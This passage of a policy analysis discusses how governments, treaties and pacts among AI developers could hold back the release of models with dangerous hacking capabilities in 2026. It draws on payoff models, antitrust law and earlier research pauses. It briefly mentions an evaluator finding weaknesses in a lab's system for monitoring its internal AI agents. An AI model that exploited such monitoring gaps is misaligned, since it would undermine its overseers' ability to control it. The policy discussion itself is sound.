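These delays are a poor analogy for safety holds in one respect. Keeping a chatbot out of France may protect French users' data, but it does little to stop a hacker elsewhere from using it to attack a French hospital.

### Talks in Beijing

Chinese officials were also considering limits. Potkin (2026), in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks said participants discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the discussions covered both open and closed models.

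Officials hadn't settled the scope or timing of any limits, and it was unclear whether any would take effect. They might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers could not release the most sensitive models publicly, or could offer them only inside China.

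Restricting only overseas access to open weights would be very difficult. Once a company publishes them in China, someone can copy them abroad, so in practice the company would have to stop publishing them altogether. Competitors elsewhere would then have a much weaker argument that an unrestricted equivalent is already available or soon will be.

Z.ai, one of the companies at the talks, postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but it cited safety, and no public evidence links the delay to the talks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so any new limits evidently didn't cover every leading model by then.

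### The case for making everyone wait

A compulsory hold can work where voluntary promises can't, because neither developer has to trust the other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both developers launch and get 2 each. If a government makes both wait, each gets 4.

If the government stops only one developer, that developer gets 0 and its rival gets 5. Anthropic was closer to this position for most of June, when it had to withdraw Fable 5 while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. The argument that no company loses by waiting holds only if the rule covers every developer with a comparable capability.

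A government can also use information that companies lack, such as intelligence about planned attacks, and its testers have no product to sell. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the June order, Amodei called for this power, based on third-party assessment and protected against political favouritism. The company objected to how the government acted and to the evidence it used.

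### Why the summer's holds drew criticism

Anthropic had particular reason to suspect unequal treatment. It was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation, but OpenAI got advance notice and could negotiate, whereas Anthropic had to shut down a product within hours.

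Companies also had no published standard to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. Both holds began before the new framework was due, which partly excuses the lack of a standard. But according to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished the framework in early August and then kept it secret. The think tank warned that a president could use undisclosed rules to favour one company. Some secrecy about the tests is easier to defend, because developers could train their models to pass a published benchmark.

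Sacks and others objected that Chinese developers would keep going while American ones waited. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Axios cited two evaluations that found Chinese systems had already caught up in cybersecurity, but AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were still four to seven months behind. A 13-day delay is 6% to 11% of that gap. If the government held every American model for 13 days, the American lead in released models would shrink by 13 days in total, not 13 days per release, as long as the companies kept developing at the same speed. The lead would shrink more if lost sales or a lack of user feedback slowed their research, or if holds lasted for months.

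Defenders had to wait as well. Anthropic's withdrawal took Mythos 5 away from the security teams it was meant for, though they should still have had Mythos Preview, since the order didn't affect the company's other models. OpenAI complained that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from cyber defenders and others. The roughly 20 companies in the preview got a 13-day head start. But in Landolt and colleagues' model, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks on average to find a flaw and ship a patch, so 13 days would rarely be enough.

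## Arrangements that could keep restraint stable

Each of the US government's holds in the summer of 2026 applied to a single company, so the company that waited had no assurance that its rivals would wait too. An arrangement to keep several developers waiting at once has to change what each of them gains by launching, allow someone to check that they are waiting, and provide for a launch by a developer that never joined.

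| Arrangement | Incentive it changes | What someone must verify | If one developer stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Fear of being the only one to wait | That members are holding | Its launch may free the members from their promise |
| Shared defender-only period | Sales lost to rivals during the wait | Which models qualify and who has access | Its public launch ends the head start |
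| Disclosure of internal models | The advantage of secrecy | That the reports are accurate | Nobody knows what it is holding |
| Outside verification | The reward for cheating quietly | Safeguards and actual use | Others can't rely on its promises |
| Liability and insurance | Profit from a harmful release | Which model caused the harm | It still pays, if a court can reach it |
| Uniform legal duty | The gain from launching first | Capabilities and compliance | Only foreign or exempt developers can do so |

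### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of slowing down rather than an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

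The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 five days later, according to Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

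Support for the letter was uneven across labs. According to a LinkedIn-based tally quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously missing. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Any pact that grew out of the letter might therefore have lacked at least two large American developers.

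The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Others suspected the companies of trying to keep out newcomers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". They could, but a company that wants to wait only if its rivals do, as in the assurance game, has a reason to ask for help with coordination. A company that would launch first whatever its rivals did could sign the same letter, so readers can't tell from a signature which kind of company signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, instead objected that the letter understated the danger.

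Pressure for an agreement grew in September. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Nine days later, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. As of early December, no developer appears to have joined a public agreement to delay a particular model or capability.

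### How earlier pauses worked

Security researchers can impose a deadline on software companies without their consent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the vendor about a flaw and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if no fix exists. A vendor that ignores the deadline leaves its customers exposed and has to explain why. Compliance is easy to see, because each report has a date and a fix is useful only once the vendor has released it. In 2020 Project Zero said vendors were fixing about 98% of its findings in time. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline for that flaw alone falls to seven days.

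Geneticists relied more on their colleagues and funders to maintain restraint. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. No one is known to have broken the pause. Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that became stricter as the danger of an experiment rose. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the field, turned these precautions into rules and could withdraw money from scientists who broke them. In 1977, a university team in a commercial race to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the institutes hadn't yet certified, and later destroyed the clones.

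In January 2012, about 40 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Two teams had already produced strains that passed through the air between ferrets. The pause lasted a year. Few laboratories had the containment facilities for this work, and most of them needed public money and journals that would publish their results, so a researcher who broke the pause risked losing both. The group ended the pause in stages. Scientists whose governments had settled their safety rules could resume in January 2013, while those working in the United States or with American funding had to wait for the US government to finish its rules.

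AI companies are much less exposed to this pressure. They earn money by launching, whereas a virologist who broke the 2012 pause might have struggled to publish. They can also use a model internally for months without outsiders noticing. Their nearest equivalent to a research funder is a supplier of computing power, but several of the largest suppliers develop AI themselves or profit when their customers do. The 90-day deadline also has a limit, because it ends with a patch that makes one flaw harmless, and no single patch can do that for a general ability to find and exploit flaws.

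### A conditional pact among five developers

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* adapts the idea of a pause to AI. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. One whose model fails stops work on it and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. The proposal cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

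Suppose five developers each have a model that can find software flaws, write exploits and attack whole networks. They face the same payoffs as in the earlier assurance game, so each should withhold its model only if the chance that all its rivals withhold theirs is above 2/3. Each developer thinks every rival is 80% likely to withhold, independently of the others. The chance that all four rivals withhold is then 0.8⁴, or 41%, which is below 2/3, so all five developers launch.

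They then draft a pact to give only defenders access for 90 days. Audits and penalties make each member 99% likely to comply, while non-members remain 80% likely to withhold the capability.

| Members | Chance that all of a member's rivals hold | Payoff from holding | Payoff from launching, before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 2.03 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.51 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 78% | 3.10 | 2.78 |
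| 5 | 96% | 3.84 | 2.96 |

The pact should therefore bind nobody until four developers have joined. Signing early is then safe, because early signers can still launch until the fourth developer signs. Without this rule, each developer might wait for the others to sign.

Suppose developers A, B, C and D join a pact to withhold AI capabilities, but developer E doesn't. On day 30, E launches a public model that finds flaws about as well as the members' models but is much worse at writing exploits and attacking networks. If the launch ends the pact, the members can release everything, including the exploit-writing and network-attack capabilities that E hasn't made available. A narrower exit rule would let them release flaw-finding up to the level of E's model, while keeping the rest for defenders until day 90.

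Suppose public access to flaw-finding causes 10 units of harm, exploit-writing 30 and network attacks 40. E's launch has already caused the first 10. A full release by the members would raise the total to 80. The narrower response would leave it close to 10, perhaps slightly higher because attackers would have more sets of safeguards to try.

An independent tester would have to measure what the public can do with E's model while its safeguards are on. The pact could allow two weeks for this and use the low end of the tester's estimate, since AISI's first comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview was soon out of date. The members would have to block flaw-finding again if E offers its model as a hosted service and later blocks it there, but they could keep their release in place if E has published the weights.

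An exit rule also makes joining less risky. If it raises a member's payoff after an outsider's launch from 0 to 1, holding becomes worthwhile at a 50% chance that everyone else holds, instead of 67%, and even a two-member pact just passes that threshold. Members would gain by exaggerating what E had released, so they shouldn't choose the tester by themselves. Penalties matter more if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If launching alone paid 5 instead of 3, a member of the five-developer pact would expect 4.88 from launching and 3.84 from holding, so keeping it to its promise would take a penalty of more than 1.04.

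### What competition law allows

A pact between competitors to delay products would be legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, and a joint delay looks a lot like one of those. Safety may not be a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public.

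Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides to pause by itself, the risk is small because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pact more effective but also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the companies had an agreement.

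Companies can't easily get assurance in advance that regulators won't challenge an agreement. The government has withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and its reviews of individual proposals often take months, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance on 23 February 2026, the Mercatus Center noted. But guidance wouldn't stop state attorneys general from suing, or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). It came nine days after the labs publicly endorsed a slower pace. The allegation doesn't show that they agreed to anything, but it gives their lawyers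 a reason to be wary of even loose coordination.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to shut out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

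Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and would welcome guidance. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This is a fair worry about the five-developer pact, because its members could set a capability threshold that only a newcomer's model would fail, or use their meetings to discuss prices.

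The government could also convene the talks itself. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out an approved voluntary agreement for national defence, and it requires officials to supervise their meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the process could cover a delay in releasing AI models. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring.

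### A shared head start for defenders

A period when only vetted defenders have access to a model is easier to justify than a general pause, because it has a practical purpose and an end date. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided whom to admit and for how long. A shared rule could require every developer whose model has comparable hacking capabilities to give vetted defenders a minimum period of access before general release. Developers bound by the rule would then not lose ordinary customers to each other by waiting. The June executive order provides for early access by trusted partners but sets no minimum period.

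The developers would have to agree when the waiting period starts. Suppose it lasts 90 days, and B develops the capability 60 days after A. If a single clock starts for everyone when A develops the capability, both can launch on day 90 and A loses its lead. If each developer has its own clock, A can launch on day 90 and B on day 150. A keeps its lead, but B's last 60 days of waiting do little to protect defenders, since attackers can already use A's model. The single clock is better for the public because it avoids this extra delay. But it gives a leader a reason to hide a new capability, or to use it only internally, until a rival is close behind.

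An auditor would need to confirm which models qualify and check that nobody outside the approved group has access. The group has to include people who can fix the flaws. Project Glasswing's large partners fixed many flaws while open-source maintainers struggled to keep up, so members might do more good by paying maintainers for their time than by waiting another month. Ninety days is well short of the 168-day window that performed best in Landolt and colleagues' model. An outsider's unrestricted launch would cut the period short, as E's did for flaw-finding.

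### Disclosing and checking internal models

A developer can't match its rivals' restraint if it doesn't know what they are withholding. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how their internal models compare with public ones, what tasks the internal models do, how long they work without human direction and which safeguards apply to them. Developers would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

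Publishing all of this could make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, full knowledge of rivals' capabilities made disaster more likely on average. The sensible compromise is to publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. Dated confidential reports would also show whether an incumbent already had a capability when a rival launched it.

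Someone has to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues note that a researcher from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says the evaluators had started work by late November. OpenAI began a similar programme that month.

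On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a board committee that receives the results.

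The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes Meta and xAI, which in July had been the most likely to stay out, but it creates no legal requirement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

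An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without having any say over when it launches. The accord contains no promise to wait, though its audits would make such a promise easier to check if companies made one later. The companies may also choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

### Liability and insurance

Liability could keep restraint stable without an agreement between rivals. The incumbent in the earlier example put the expected harm from release at 20, and would have kept waiting after its rival's launch if that figure had been above 30. The prospect of lawsuits could raise it above 30.

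Proving who caused the harm would be difficult. A hospital that suffered an AI-assisted attack would have to find out which model the attacker used. The developer could then argue that a rival's model would have worked just as well. If courts accepted this version of the marginal-risk argument, each new launch would reduce every other developer's liability and weaken the incentive to wait just when it was most needed. A small company may also be unable to pay, as Clearview's settlement showed.

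Compulsory insurance would help with the second problem, because an insurer could demand an audit before agreeing to cover a release. In the American nuclear industry, each operator must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives every operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar fund for AI would give A, B, C and D a financial stake in E's safeguards, but only if the law made E join.

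Insurers have decades of experience with reactors and almost none with catastrophic misuse of AI. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If insurers won't cover a capability at all, requiring insurance for it would in effect ban it. A foreign developer that publishes its weights could ignore the requirement unless it had assets or customers in the country that imposed it.

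### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. It doesn't set a minimum wait before a release, so a company could include a competitor clause in its framework, launch the day after a rival and still comply, as long as it was honest about what it was doing.

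The law covers internal use. Developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, normally every quarter. But Kwon and Casper point out that the law leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and that the state receives summaries rather than the underlying test data. California also has no register of the developers it covers and no independent way to check what they report.

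New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on internal use. Developers must register, which helps the state find them, but they don't have to register their internal systems. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have created a duty to wait by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

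Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits should fill part of the verification gap that Kwon and Casper found in California and New York, but an annual audit would often come too late to affect a particular launch.

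The EU AI Act reaches further, at least on paper. Kwon and Casper think its wording about systems put into service for a company's "own use" covers internal deployment, with a narrow exception for systems made solely for scientific research. However, a developer must provide a detailed report on a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the market. The developer also decides which later changes are big enough to require a new assessment. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so it can stop a release even though the Act sets no standard waiting period.

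### Proposals for a legal duty to wait

Congress was considering stronger rules by December. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. If the regulator held every developer to the same standard, none could gain by launching before approval, and the companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. But the requirement wouldn't affect internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2.

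Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Registered evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

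The high threshold would protect companies from arbitrary holds like the ones they complained about in the summer. But it might not catch the small increases in risk that compound when several developers launch in turn.

Amodei has since proposed that developers pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Unlike a licence to release, this pause would apply to internal deployment, so a developer could break it without launching anything. Someone would therefore have to verify compliance from inside the company.

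It would also reduce the American lead more than a hold on releases would, because it would slow development itself and successive pauses could add up. Two pauses would take four to six months, close to the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI estimated for open-weight models in cybersecurity. The lead would shrink less if people could continue much of the research without the new model, or if foreign developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

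Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would probably require an agreement with China, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Amodei also wants international coordination, but considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. For a shorter hold, such as 90 days for defenders to repair software, a domestic rule could be enough if no foreign developer was about to publish the same capability.
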